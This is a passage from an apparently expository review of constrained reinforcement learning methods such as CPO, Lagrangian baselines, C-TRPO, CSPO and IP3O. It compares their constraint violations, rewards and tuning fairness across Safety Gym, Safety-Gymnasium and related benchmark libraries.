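The difference during training is much clearer. C-TRPO accumulated less violation than TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, although the two were close on PointPush. CPO accumulated less than both TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on all eight. The CPO result is more persuasive because Milosevic and colleagues used CPO only as a baseline and had no reason to favor it. It also agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which the primal-dual baseline usually ended up feasible but had larger violations during training.

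Part of C-TRPO's advantage may come from its recovery rule, which has a threshold of 20, or 80% of the cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian had no such margin. It would also have exceeded 25 less often if it had been run with a target of 20.

*CSPO* introduces an algorithm of the same name, which adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian. The correction acts only when the predicted cost is over the limit, and it adapts to how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. The experiments covered nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and 5 seeds. All baselines ran in OmniSafe, a public library of constrained algorithms.

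CSPO's final cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded the limit on four, by less than 2 units on three of them. CSPO had the higher return on eight tasks, but the two methods' 95% confidence intervals for return overlap on every task except Hopper, where CSPO's return was 1,692 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 607. With 5 seeds, this overlap leaves most of CSPO's leads uncertain. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS (2,871) and C-TRPO (2,749) had higher returns than CSPO (2,008) and were also within the limit.

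The stronger result is that CSPO recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. Depending on the task, CSPO took an average of 2.3 to 8.2 epochs of 20,000 steps each to return to the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian took 5.1 to 26.3. CSPO also had fewer violations on seven tasks. On Ant the two methods had almost the same number, and on PointButton CSPO had more, 104 compared with 83.

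### Methods that aim below the limit

A method can appear safer than a Lagrangian baseline because it aims for a lower cost. IP3O, which Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is an example. It adds to P3O's penalty a small bonus for staying under the limit. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is a fixed factor, 20 in the experiments, times

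x when x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0.

The bonus grows as the cost falls below the limit and levels off at 20α. According to one of the paper's theorems, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the factor is large enough. This fails even for the earlier robot with an aggressiveness setting, where the right multiplier was about 0.39. At the limit of 25, IP3O's penalty still rises by 20 per unit of cost, so the robot gains by lowering its cost further. In practice, α sets a safety margin below the limit. The penalized optimum has a cost of 24.6 with α = 0.1, 23.1 with α = 0.5 and 21.2 with α = 1. With α = 0.5, its return is 12.4, compared with 13.2 for the constrained optimum.

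Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on four speed-limited robots, the Goal and Button navigation tasks, and four tasks from Bullet Safety Gym. The limit was 25 for every task, and the baselines, including PPO-Lagrangian, came from OmniSafe. IP3O had the lowest overall violation on the speed-limited robots and in Bullet Safety Gym. On the navigation tasks, its returns were competitive or better, but its policies often exceeded the limit, and its violation was slightly higher than that of the best baseline.

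These results depend on α, which was 0.5 for the speed-limited robots, 1 for Bullet Safety Gym and 0.1 for navigation. In a separate test on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the return but led to frequent violations. Running PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 23 or 21 would show how much of IP3O's safety comes from the margin alone.

The runs were also short, at 500 epochs of 5,000 steps. Navigation episodes last 1,000 steps, so each epoch contains only five. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, a mean over five episodes is typically off by about 9 units, which makes a multiplier's updates erratic. CSPO's experiments used 20 such episodes per epoch, which halves the error. But IP3O's penalty depends on the same noisy average, so the noise does not obviously favor either method.

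The choice of safety measure can have the same effect as a margin. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) proposed CCPO in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. CCPO learns to predict the risk of future violations. When the gradient for return conflicts with the gradient for reducing this risk, CCPO removes from each the part that opposes the other and follows a combination of what remains. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every such update raises the return and lowers the risk. CCPO targets near-minimal risk, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian methods may use all of the allowed cost.

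On four navigation tasks with 5 seeds, Hao and colleagues measured the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Task | Violations, CCPO | Violations, CPO | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, CCPO | Return, CPO | Return, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% | 23.7 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| CarGoal | 0.5% | 46.9% | 48.5% | 28.6 | 12.7 | 25.8 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 25.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
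| RacecarGoal | 4.5% | 26.1% | 17.6% | 13.9 | 17.7 | 3.3 |

CCPO had higher returns and lower violation rates than PPO-Lagrangian in all four tasks. However, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian may have met their limit on average cost in PointGoal and CarGoal despite violation rates near 50%. If an episode counts as a violation when its cost exceeds the limit, a policy whose average cost equals the limit, with episode costs spread evenly around it, has a violation rate of 50%. A lower limit would have reduced the two algorithms' violation rates, but probably also their returns, so the choice of limit does not explain why CCPO had higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian.

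Hao and colleagues' other test has a better standard of comparison, the best possible policy, which can be computed because the physics are simple. A car must stop before hitting a fixed obstacle, using as little braking effort as possible. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 starting positions with 1.05% more braking effort than the optimum. CPO also stopped safely from all 15, but with 39% more effort than the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP each failed to stop safely from at least one position. The baselines' results may depend on how well Hao and colleagues tuned them, but that tuning doesn't affect the 1.05% gap between CCPO and the optimum.

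### How hard the inventors tuned the baseline

Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for their baseline's multiplier. CPO has no such rate, so they tuned the baseline more in this respect. Their choice among three values for the setting that controls how the algorithms estimate cost advantages may have favored CPO. The largest value made "the algorithm," presumably CPO, take unsafe steps. They then used the smallest value for every method on the ant and the humanoid, although the middle one worked nearly as well.

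Later papers tuned the new method more than the baseline. *CSPO* gave PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier the same initial value (0.001) and learning rate (0.035) on all nine tasks, but set the new method's strength parameter, α, to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. With α at zero, CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian, so a search over α includes the baseline as a candidate, and the best candidate can hardly do worse than the baseline on the runs used to select it. A fairer comparison would also let PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate differ between the two types of task.

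This could matter, because the paper's own appendix shows that PPO-Lagrangian's results change markedly as the initial multiplier and its learning rate are varied over four values each. A high initial multiplier often makes the algorithm too cautious, while a low one can lead to long violations or oscillation. The main comparison uses only one pair of values.

IP3O used a different α for each collection of tasks. Milosevic and colleagues kept C-TRPO's settings the same on all eight test tasks. But they chose its barrier function because it performed best in their experiments, and they studied its other two settings on Ant, one of the eight. Hao and colleagues gave all methods comparable networks and training budgets, which removes some sources of unfairness but does not ensure equal tuning.

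Experiments can favor a new method without any bad faith. Inventors spend months finding and fixing problems in their own method, but they often run the baseline unchanged from its library. An algorithm that loses to PPO-Lagrangian is also less likely to become a paper. Wins reported by a method's inventors are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of wins in comparisons run by people with no stake in the result.

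### The same baseline in different papers

If baselines were tuned equally well in every paper, PPO-Lagrangian would score about the same on a given task in each. The C-TRPO and CSPO papers share six tasks, and both report results from 5 seeds run for 10 million steps. The table gives returns, with costs in parentheses.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, C-TRPO paper | PPO-Lagrangian, CSPO paper | C-TRPO, C-TRPO paper | C-TRPO, CSPO paper |
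|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,211 (28.9) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,099 (18.8) | 3,043 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,034 (23.2) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,834 (20.0) | 2,749 (15.3) |
| Humanoid | 5,815 (12.7) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,513 (12.2) | 5,451 (15.9) |
| Hopper | 240 (38.8) | 607 (22.6) | 1,669 (20.4) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| CarButton | 0.3 (39.2) | 0.5 (25.8) | 1.0 (36.8) | 0.7 (34.8) |
| PointGoal | 9.4 (22.5) | 21.8 (22.0) | 20.9 (29.6) | 19.3 (24.8) |

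The differences are large enough to reverse some conclusions. On PointGoal, C-TRPO's return was more than twice PPO-Lagrangian's in the C-TRPO paper, but lower than PPO-Lagrangian's in the CSPO paper. On HalfCheetah, CSPO's return was 2,008 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 1,841 in the CSPO paper. In the C-TRPO paper, PPO-Lagrangian's return on the same task was 3,034, also within the limit.

Differences in settings or code are a more likely explanation for the gap between the C-TRPO and CSPO papers' PPO-Lagrangian results on PointGoal than differences in how they evaluated the policy. Milosevic and colleagues evaluated it at the end of training in the C-TRPO paper, whereas *CSPO* averages over the last 100 epochs. A single evaluation can fall at a low point in an oscillating run, but the C-TRPO paper's confidence interval runs only from about 8 to 11, so nearly all the runs would have had to be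 at a low point at the same time. Hao and colleagues report 19.3, which is closer to the CSPO paper's figure.

Methods that once won in their inventors' own papers have also fared less well as baselines:

- PCPO earned less than CPO on seven of the eight tasks in the C-TRPO paper. On Ant it earned 1,710 and CPO 3,107, and the CSPO paper has similar figures of 1,729 and 3,056.
- FOCOPS earned less than CPO on three of Hao and colleagues' four navigation tasks, and on five of the eight tasks in the C-TRPO paper.
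- CUP's final cost in the C-TRPO paper was more than 10 units over a limit of 25 on four tasks, and reached 71.5 on CarButton.
- P3O had less total violation than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks in the C-TRPO paper, but it was sometimes so cautious that it learned little. On RacecarCircle its return was 0.9, compared with 30.9 for PPO-Lagrangian.

These reruns don't show that the original results were wrong, because the tasks were often different and the later inventors had no more reason to tune PCPO or FOCOPS than to tune PPO-Lagrangian. PCPO and FOCOPS may have dropped in rank because tuning was again uneven, this time in favor of the newer methods.

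### The case for default settings

There are good reasons to compare methods at their default settings. Many people who use a public library will run its defaults, so the comparison shows what they can expect. Tuning also requires a full training run for every setting tried, and if training takes place on a physical robot, any constraint violations in those runs happen on the robot. Achiam and colleagues cite as an advantage of CPO that it doesn't require choosing a learning rate for its multiplier.

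Testing whether one method needs less tuning than another requires varying the settings of both, as the appendix to *CSPO* does. CSPO reached similar final returns and costs with initial multipliers between 0.001 and 0.05, and was too cautious only at 0.1, the highest value tried. The multiplier's learning rate affected the course of CSPO's training more than its final result, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more at some rates than at others.

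CSPO has its own setting to choose, α, but the paper also tests a rule that sets α to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1. For example, at a cost of 30 and a limit of 25, α would be 0.2. This version kept to the limit about as well as the version with a fixed α but did not consistently improve the return. CSPO's results therefore do not seem to depend heavily on choosing α by hand.

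The disagreement between papers is some evidence for the inventors' case. C-TRPO's return differed by less than 8% between the two papers on five of the six shared tasks (all but CarButton), while PPO-Lagrangian's differed by a factor of more than 1.6 on three of them. If different settings or code caused this, PPO-Lagrangian is more fragile in practice, even if careful tuning can make it as good as C-TRPO. CPO was also fairly consistent between these two papers, but not everywhere. On CarGoal, its return was 26.7 in the CSPO paper and 12.7 in Hao and colleagues' experiments, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 27.7 and 25.8.

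## The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

Joshua Achiam, first author of the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, was joint first author with Alex Ray of the 2019 paper on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In the 2017 experiments, CPO had kept closer to the cost limit than a learned multiplier did. Ray and colleagues found the opposite in a larger comparison on Safety Gym's tasks, where CPO exceeded the limit in almost all cases while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian more or less met it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release announcement, calls the results preliminary and reports that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO".

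The usual suspicion that inventors' experiments favor their own algorithms does not apply here, because Ray and colleagues were introducing a benchmark. Achiam, one of the coauthors, had also helped develop CPO, so he had reason to want it to do well.

### Tasks and training

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels and must coordinate them to turn or go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk as well as navigate.

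Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it travels to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box into a target area. The unsafe elements are danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons other than the highlighted one. Each combination of robot and task has two levels, the second with many more unsafe elements, for a total of 18 constrained tasks. Another nine tasks have no unsafe elements and are for checking whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

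The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, no matter how many things it touches. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot has to react to what its sensors detect and can't memorize a safe path, whereas the edges of the safe strip in the Circle tasks of 2017 never moved.

Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a feasible policy could be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps on average. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000 (about 330 updates), and Doggo for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000 (about 1,670 updates). With three seeds per task, each algorithm had 54 runs. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably, and they warn that the results don't show the best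 any of the algorithms could do.

### Scores and ranking

Returns and costs differ greatly between tasks, so the paper compares each run with unconstrained PPO on the same task before averaging:

- normalized return = return / PPO's return
- normalized violation = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25)
- normalized cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and PPO finishes with a return of 20 and a cost of 100. A policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 40 then has a normalized return of 10/20 = 0.5 and a normalized violation of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.2. These two scores describe the end of training, while the cost rate covers the whole run. The cost rate counts all unsafe steps, including those in episodes that stay within the limit, because Ray and colleagues argue that equal costs usually mean equal risk.

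The ranking rule places any agent over the limit below every agent within it, whatever their returns. Between two feasible agents, one ranks higher only if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The same rule applies to averages over many tasks, where an algorithm counts as feasible if its average violation is zero or within noise of zero.

### Results

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
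|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On a task where PPO ends with a cost of 100, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 69, and one of 0.018 to a cost of about 26. The Lagrangian methods' small violations may reflect scatter around the limit rather than an average cost above it, because runs that end below the limit don't offset runs that end above it in the score. If final costs were scattered around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, the average excess would be 2 units, or 0.027 on this scale, even with an average cost exactly at the limit.

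CPO was also less safe during training, with an average cost rate 2.4 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian. This result is more damaging to CPO because its main purpose was safety throughout training. A Lagrangian method that overcorrects and spends many updates far below the limit does get a lower cost rate as a result, but that can't explain why CPO was still so far over the limit at the end.

TRPO-Lagrangian is the best algorithm to compare with CPO because the two differ mainly in how they set the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian also uses a different underlying optimizer, which affected performance. On the Point tasks, unconstrained TRPO achieved a 44% higher return than unconstrained PPO. The 2017 baseline was also similar to TRPO-Lagrangian, so the two studies got conflicting results from nearly the same pair of algorithms.

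The split by robot shows where the averages come from. Each cell gives the normalized return, with the violation in parentheses.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 (0.054) | 0.565 (0.014) | 1.005 (0.353) | 1.436 (0.975) |
| Car | 0.373 (0.004) | 0.374 (0.022) | 0.794 (0.361) | 1.158 (0.909) |
| Doggo | 0.0 (0.021) | 0.054 (0.019) | 0.552 (1.065) | 0.688 (1.513) |

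The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the limit, but it got almost no return. Without constraints, the same robot learned to walk and got high returns. Ray and colleagues conclude that none of the constrained algorithms they tried could learn to walk safely. The penalty may have grown too early. In 2017, the multiplier started at zero, which let the ant learn to run before the penalty became large. Doggo moves about even under a random policy, so it may run into hazards and drive up its multiplier before it has learned to walk anywhere useful.

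CPO violated the constraint more than unconstrained PPO did on Doggo, but this comparison is a little unfair because CPO builds on TRPO, which was less safe than PPO on this robot. Compared with TRPO, CPO removed about 64% of the excess cost on Point, 60% on Car and 30% on Doggo, the robot that was hardest to control.

CPO's violation score was 0.757 on level 1 and 0.428 on level 2, but the lower score doesn't show that CPO came closer to the limit on the more dangerous level 2 tasks. Unconstrained agents incur far more cost on level 2, which makes the score's denominator larger. If PPO's cost were 60 on a level 1 task and 200 on the level 2 version, these scores would put CPO about 26 units over the limit on the first and 75 over on the second.

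### What the Lagrangian methods won

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian but ranked below it because it exceeded the limit. Under the ranking rule, no amount of reward makes up for that. The rule suits a limit that marks a real boundary of acceptable risk. For Doggo, though, it ranks a robot that accomplishes nothing above one that does the task unsafely, and a designer could use neither.

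By a rough calculation, CPO balanced reward and cost better than a mixture of TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian would have. If a robot used TRPO's policy in 52% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian's in the rest, its violation would be about the same as CPO's, but its normalized return would be about 0.72, compared with 0.784 for CPO. The same calculation slightly favours CPO on each of the three robots. CPO therefore earned a reasonable return for the cost it incurred, but it did not meet the designer's cost limit. It is unknown whether CPO would have matched TRPO-Lagrangian's return with a target low enough to bring its true cost down to 25, because every constrained run used a limit of 25.

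Over all 18 tasks, neither Lagrangian method beats the other under the rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. On the Point tasks alone, TRPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures, though its cost rate was only slightly lower (0.274 against 0.278).

### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those on which CPO had succeeded. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that the results indicate that CPO constrained the surrogate cost correctly, and he therefore surmises that the error lay in the surrogate itself. On this account, the solver found steps that kept the surrogate cost within the limit, but the new policies' actual costs were higher than the surrogate had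 predicted.

TRPO-Lagrangian also relies on a surrogate, yet Ray and colleagues note that the Lagrangian methods held the limit despite approximation errors. The way each algorithm sets its multiplier may explain the difference. In the earlier example with two parameters, the gradients were (30, 40) for return and (0, 50) for cost. At a cost of exactly 25, CPO raised the first parameter by 0.141 and predicted no change in cost. Suppose the surrogate is wrong, and each unit of the first parameter actually adds 20 to the cost. The cost then rises to 27.8. At each later update, CPO corrects for the measured excess and predicts a cost of 25, but it repeats the same error, and the measured cost settles at about 27.6.

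TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same faulty gradients, but its multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25. The cost may oscillate around the limit, but it can't stay above it indefinitely. CPO discards its multiplier after each update, so no such correction accumulates. In a later chapter on rules for the multiplier, Achiam makes the related point that the accumulated term is necessary to eliminate lasting violations. Neither he nor Ray and colleagues tested this explanation of CPO's failure, and the excess cost in the example is much smaller than those in Safety Gym. But the explanation is consistent with a surrogate cost within the limit, a true cost above it, and a Lagrangian method that controls the cost despite the same errors.

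The claim that the tasks are harder is plausible but partly circular, since the main evidence for it is that CPO failed on them. CPO removed the smallest share of excess cost on Doggo, the robot with the most joints, which gives the claim some independent support. But CPO also failed with Point, a very simple robot, so difficulty of control can't be the only reason. Random layouts and several kinds of hazard may make costs harder to predict even when movement is easy.

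Ray and colleagues also ran CPO without cost shaping, unlike the original 2017 experiments, which added a learned safety margin to the cost in four of the five tasks. If a robot spends ten steps in an unsafe area and the network that computes the margin predicts this perfectly 20 steps ahead, the shaped cost is at least 30, compared with a true cost of 10. A policy's shaped cost could therefore be well over the limit while its true cost was within it.

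Shaping might therefore have fixed CPO's constraint violations in Safety Gym, probably with some loss of reward. But its absence does not explain the reversal. When Achiam and colleagues removed the shaping in 2017, CPO still came close to satisfying the true limit. Without shaping in 2019, it exceeded the limit by more than half as much as unconstrained PPO did, so something else must have changed between the two studies. The Lagrangian methods also ran without shaping in 2019, so omitting it favoured neither side.

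The batches were also smaller. In 2017, each batch held 200 episodes for the ant in the Circle task and more than 3,000 for the point mass in Gather. In Safety Gym, each held 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, so CPO had a noisier estimate of its current cost. This noise probably doesn't explain why the cost stayed far above the limit, because the errors fall on both sides of the true value and would more naturally make the cost fluctuate around the limit. CPO's violation was also worst on Doggo, which had larger batches than Point and Car. Noise in the cost gradient is harder to rule out, because it can make each corrective step less effective.

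Tuning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In 2017, CPO's safety on the larger robots depended on how it estimated cost advantages, and adjusting this might have helped in Safety Gym. Later experiments give some reason to suspect the settings or the code. In the C-TRPO paper, CPO accumulated less violation during training than TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal, CarButton and PointPush, which share their names with Safety Gym tasks. Total violation differs from the cost rate, but CPO would be unlikely to do well on total violation if it stayed as far over the limit as it did in 2019.

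Chance is a much weaker explanation for CPO's failure, which appears in averages over 54 runs, on all three robots and at both levels. The gap between 0.593 and 0.018 is far too wide to come from a few unlucky seeds. However, three seeds are too few to separate PPO-Lagrangian from TRPO-Lagrangian on a single task, and the summary tables give no margins of error.

The 2019 study is therefore strong evidence that its implementation of CPO did not enforce the limit, and that a learned multiplier with a similar trust region did. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Ray and colleagues reported no runs of CPO with shaping, a lower limit or larger batches on the same tasks, which would have distinguished between several of the explanations.

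### Achiam's account in 2021

Achiam covers the work in chronological order, with a chapter each on CPO, Safety Gym and what followed. In the introduction, Achiam still gives the original objection to Lagrangian methods, that they adapt too slowly to prevent violations. Achiam then reports that Safety Gym, using a more comprehensive set of tasks, produced surprising results that conflicted with the earlier experiments.

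The 2019 paper said that approximation errors appeared to prevent CPO from fully satisfying the constraints in virtually all the environments. His thesis chapter on Safety Gym is blunter, saying that CPO "fails to enforce the constraints in nearly every Safety Gym environment". The next chapter, which comes from a separate paper with other co-authors, says that Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better and that approximation error caused CPO to fail "in some cases", but the 2019 results support the stronger claim.

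In the work that followed, Achiam kept the learned multiplier and changed its update rule instead of repairing CPO's surrogate. He aimed to combine the Lagrangian methods' reliability across tasks with CPO's quick reactions. In the abstract, he describes the change as a small modification of the Lagrangian baseline, which CPO had been meant to improve on.

In the epilogue, Achiam discusses tuning at length, but about his separate research on rewards that encourage an agent to explore. A later study compared several such methods on more equal terms and found that many of their reported gains disappeared. He speculates that methods built on the same idea should perform about equally well once equally tuned. He doesn't apply this to CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, although the two are closely related and Ray and colleagues had tuned them by hand.

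In his closing remarks on safety, he writes that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards are crude versions of those that real robots face. He adds that even the best constrained algorithm would not make a question-answering system give correct medical advice unless someone first assembled reliable medical data and ways to measure the answers.

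## Later benchmarks and uses outside simulation

In the 2019 study, CPO ended far over the cost limit on average, while TRPO-Lagrangian ended very close to it. Other researchers have since rerun both algorithms with different code. CPO again had the higher cost on navigation tasks, but the margin depended heavily on the code. On tasks where the only constraint is a speed limit, CPO stayed within that limit at least as often as TRPO-Lagrangian.

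### The same algorithms in four libraries

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated and extended the Safety Gym tasks and released SafePO, a library of constrained algorithms. To check SafePO, they also ran two older libraries on ten of the tasks: Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI released alongside the 2019 study, and the library that Gronauer (2022) used in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a fourth library, covers the same tasks. The table shows the final cost, against a limit of 25, on the four navigation tasks common to all the libraries.

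| Task and algorithm | OpenAI's 2019 code | Gronauer's code | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, CPO | 50 | 51 | 28 | 29 |
| PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| PointButton, CPO | 75 | 81 | 40 | 40 |
| PointButton, TRPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 22 | 32 | 31 |
| CarGoal, CPO | 62 | 31 | 41 | 43 |
| CarGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 23 | 27 | 27 |
| CarButton, CPO | 91 | 83 | 44 | 38 |
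| CarButton, TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 16 | 27 | 38 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in all 16 cases, and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 7. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost in every case, though on CarButton in OmniSafe the difference was only 0.3. The 2019 finding that TRPO-Lagrangian has a lower cost than CPO therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's code.

CPO's average cost on these tasks was 70 with OpenAI's code and 38 with SafePO, so its excess over the limit of 25 fell from 45 to 13. More than two thirds of the excess therefore came from the code or its settings, not the algorithm itself. This makes tuning a more likely explanation for much of CPO's poor performance in 2019.

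With OpenAI's code, CPO had a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but also earned a higher return on all four tasks, averaging 0.70 of unconstrained PPO's return against 0.40. With SafePO, CPO's cost was also higher, but both algorithms averaged 0.44 of unconstrained PPO's return.

The four libraries amount to roughly three separate tests, because SafePO and OmniSafe are not independent. Jiaming Ji is the first author of both papers, and some of the scores are almost identical. For example, on a humanoid with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is 2.38 times its limit in both.

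### Navigation and speed limits

The main comparison by Ji and colleagues covers 20 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limited robots. OmniSafe reports results on 8 navigation tasks and the same 6 robots after 10 million training steps. The averages below are calculated from the published scores. Tasks where the algorithm met the limit count as zero excess, and returns are relative to unconstrained PPO.

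| Algorithm | Tasks within limit, SafePO (of 26) | Average excess, SafePO | Average return, SafePO | Tasks within limit, OmniSafe (of 14) | Average navigation cost, OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 8 | 32.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 8.0 | 0.63 | 7 | 28.7 |
| CPO | 14 | 11.0 | 0.64 | 6 | 40.1 |
| PCPO | 15 | 9.6 | 0.41 | 7 | 42.8 |
| CUP | 17 | 15.3 | 0.45 | 7 | 78.6 |
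| FOCOPS | 12 | 15.9 | 0.40 | 6 | 33.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often in both libraries. In SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on fewer tasks than CPO but exceeded it by less on average, because four of its misses were by less than a tenth of the limit. Counting only the tasks within the limit gives those four misses the same weight as CPO's miss on AntButton, where its cost was 100.

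In 2019, CPO earned more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's return, but in SafePO their returns were level. One SafePO task, PointPush, raised CPO's average because CPO earned more than twice as much there as unconstrained PPO. Without this task, the averages are 0.62 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.58 for CPO.

CPO met the cost limit on all six speed-limited robots in both libraries, but on only 8 of 20 navigation tasks in SafePO and none of 8 in OmniSafe. Speed costs depend only on the robot's own motion, whereas navigation costs also depend on random layouts and are probably harder to predict. Since the algorithm is the same for both types of task within each library, the difference supports the view that the surrogate causes CPO's failures.

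TRPO-Lagrangian's worst result with a speed limit was on the humanoid, where OmniSafe reports a cost of 59.6 with a standard deviation of 117. This wide spread suggests that a few runs failed badly while the rest were fine.

On the Button tasks, staying within the cost limit is little evidence of a good policy. Unconstrained PPO earned between 17 and 27 on the four Button tasks in OmniSafe, while none of the six constrained algorithms in the table earned more than 7 on any of them. A much cruder method, which runs TRPO and ends the episode when the cost budget runs out, earned between 4.3 and 9.5, more than TRPO-Lagrangian on each Button task. Its cost was at or under 25 on all 14 tasks. On all four Button tasks, the cost was 25.00 with no spread, so the cutoff was enforcing the limit rather than the policy. Such a rule could suit a wheeled robot that can safely stop, but not a drone in flight.

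Final scores also leave out what happens during training. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit than CPO's did. This agrees with the C-TRPO experiments, in which CPO accumulated less constraint violation than either Lagrangian method.

Ji also helped develop CUP, so the Safety-Gymnasium team had an algorithm of its own in the comparison. The results show no obvious favouritism. In SafePO, CUP met the cost limit on the second-highest number of tasks, but in OmniSafe it had by far the highest navigation cost.

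### Tuning each algorithm on each task

Gronauer tried nine settings per constrained algorithm on each of 16 tasks, with four seeds per setting, and kept the setting with the best return among those that met the limit. By contrast, libraries usually run one set of default settings on every task. The robots were a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. Two of the four task types, Circle and Gather, came from the original CPO paper, as did one of the algorithms, the primal-dual baseline that CPO had outperformed in 2017. Gronauer did not test PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS or CUP, and none of the algorithms was his own.

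| Algorithm | Tasks within limit (of 16) | Average return (TRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 0.48 |
| Primal-dual baseline from 2017 | 12 | 0.43 |
| CPO | 13 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 14 | 0.34 |

With this much tuning, CPO met the limit as often as TRPO-Lagrangian. On the ten tasks where both met it, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return on seven, CPO on two, and they tied on one. CPO's shortcoming was now low return, whereas in the 2019 result it was exceeding the limit.

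Gronauer attributes CPO's safety to reducing exploration noise, the randomness an agent adds to its actions to discover better ones. When he reduced the noise steadily to zero during training, CPO met the limit even without the cost shaping used in 2017. With constant noise, as in 2019, a robot that passes close to a hazard will sometimes enter it by chance. But Gronauer also chose the best of nine settings for each task, so his experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the noise.

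The settings may explain CPO's low returns. Gronauer tried trust regions of up to 0.01 for TRPO-Lagrangian and the primal-dual baseline, but only up to 0.001 for CPO and PCPO. Achiam and colleagues had used 0.01 for CPO. A smaller trust region makes the surrogate more reliable but slows learning, and training stopped after a fixed number of updates. On the ant's Circle task, CPO earned 0.33 of TRPO's return and the primal-dual baseline earned 0.73, both within the limit. In Achiam and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which used equal trust regions, CPO's return was no lower than the baseline's.

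CPO did have an advantage on the Run tasks, where the robot speeds down an avenue and can exceed the limit within a few updates. The primal-dual baseline finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian finished at 1.6 times the limit with the drone. CPO was never more than 5% over. A multiplier that starts low should do worst on tasks like these, because it has little time to rise. In Gather, where costs are rare, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 9% with the ball and 35% with the car, while CPO met it with all four robots.

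No single setting kept costs within the limit on every task. Gronauer therefore recommends comparing algorithms over a grid of settings, because a comparison at one setting can be misleading.

### A cost limit of zero

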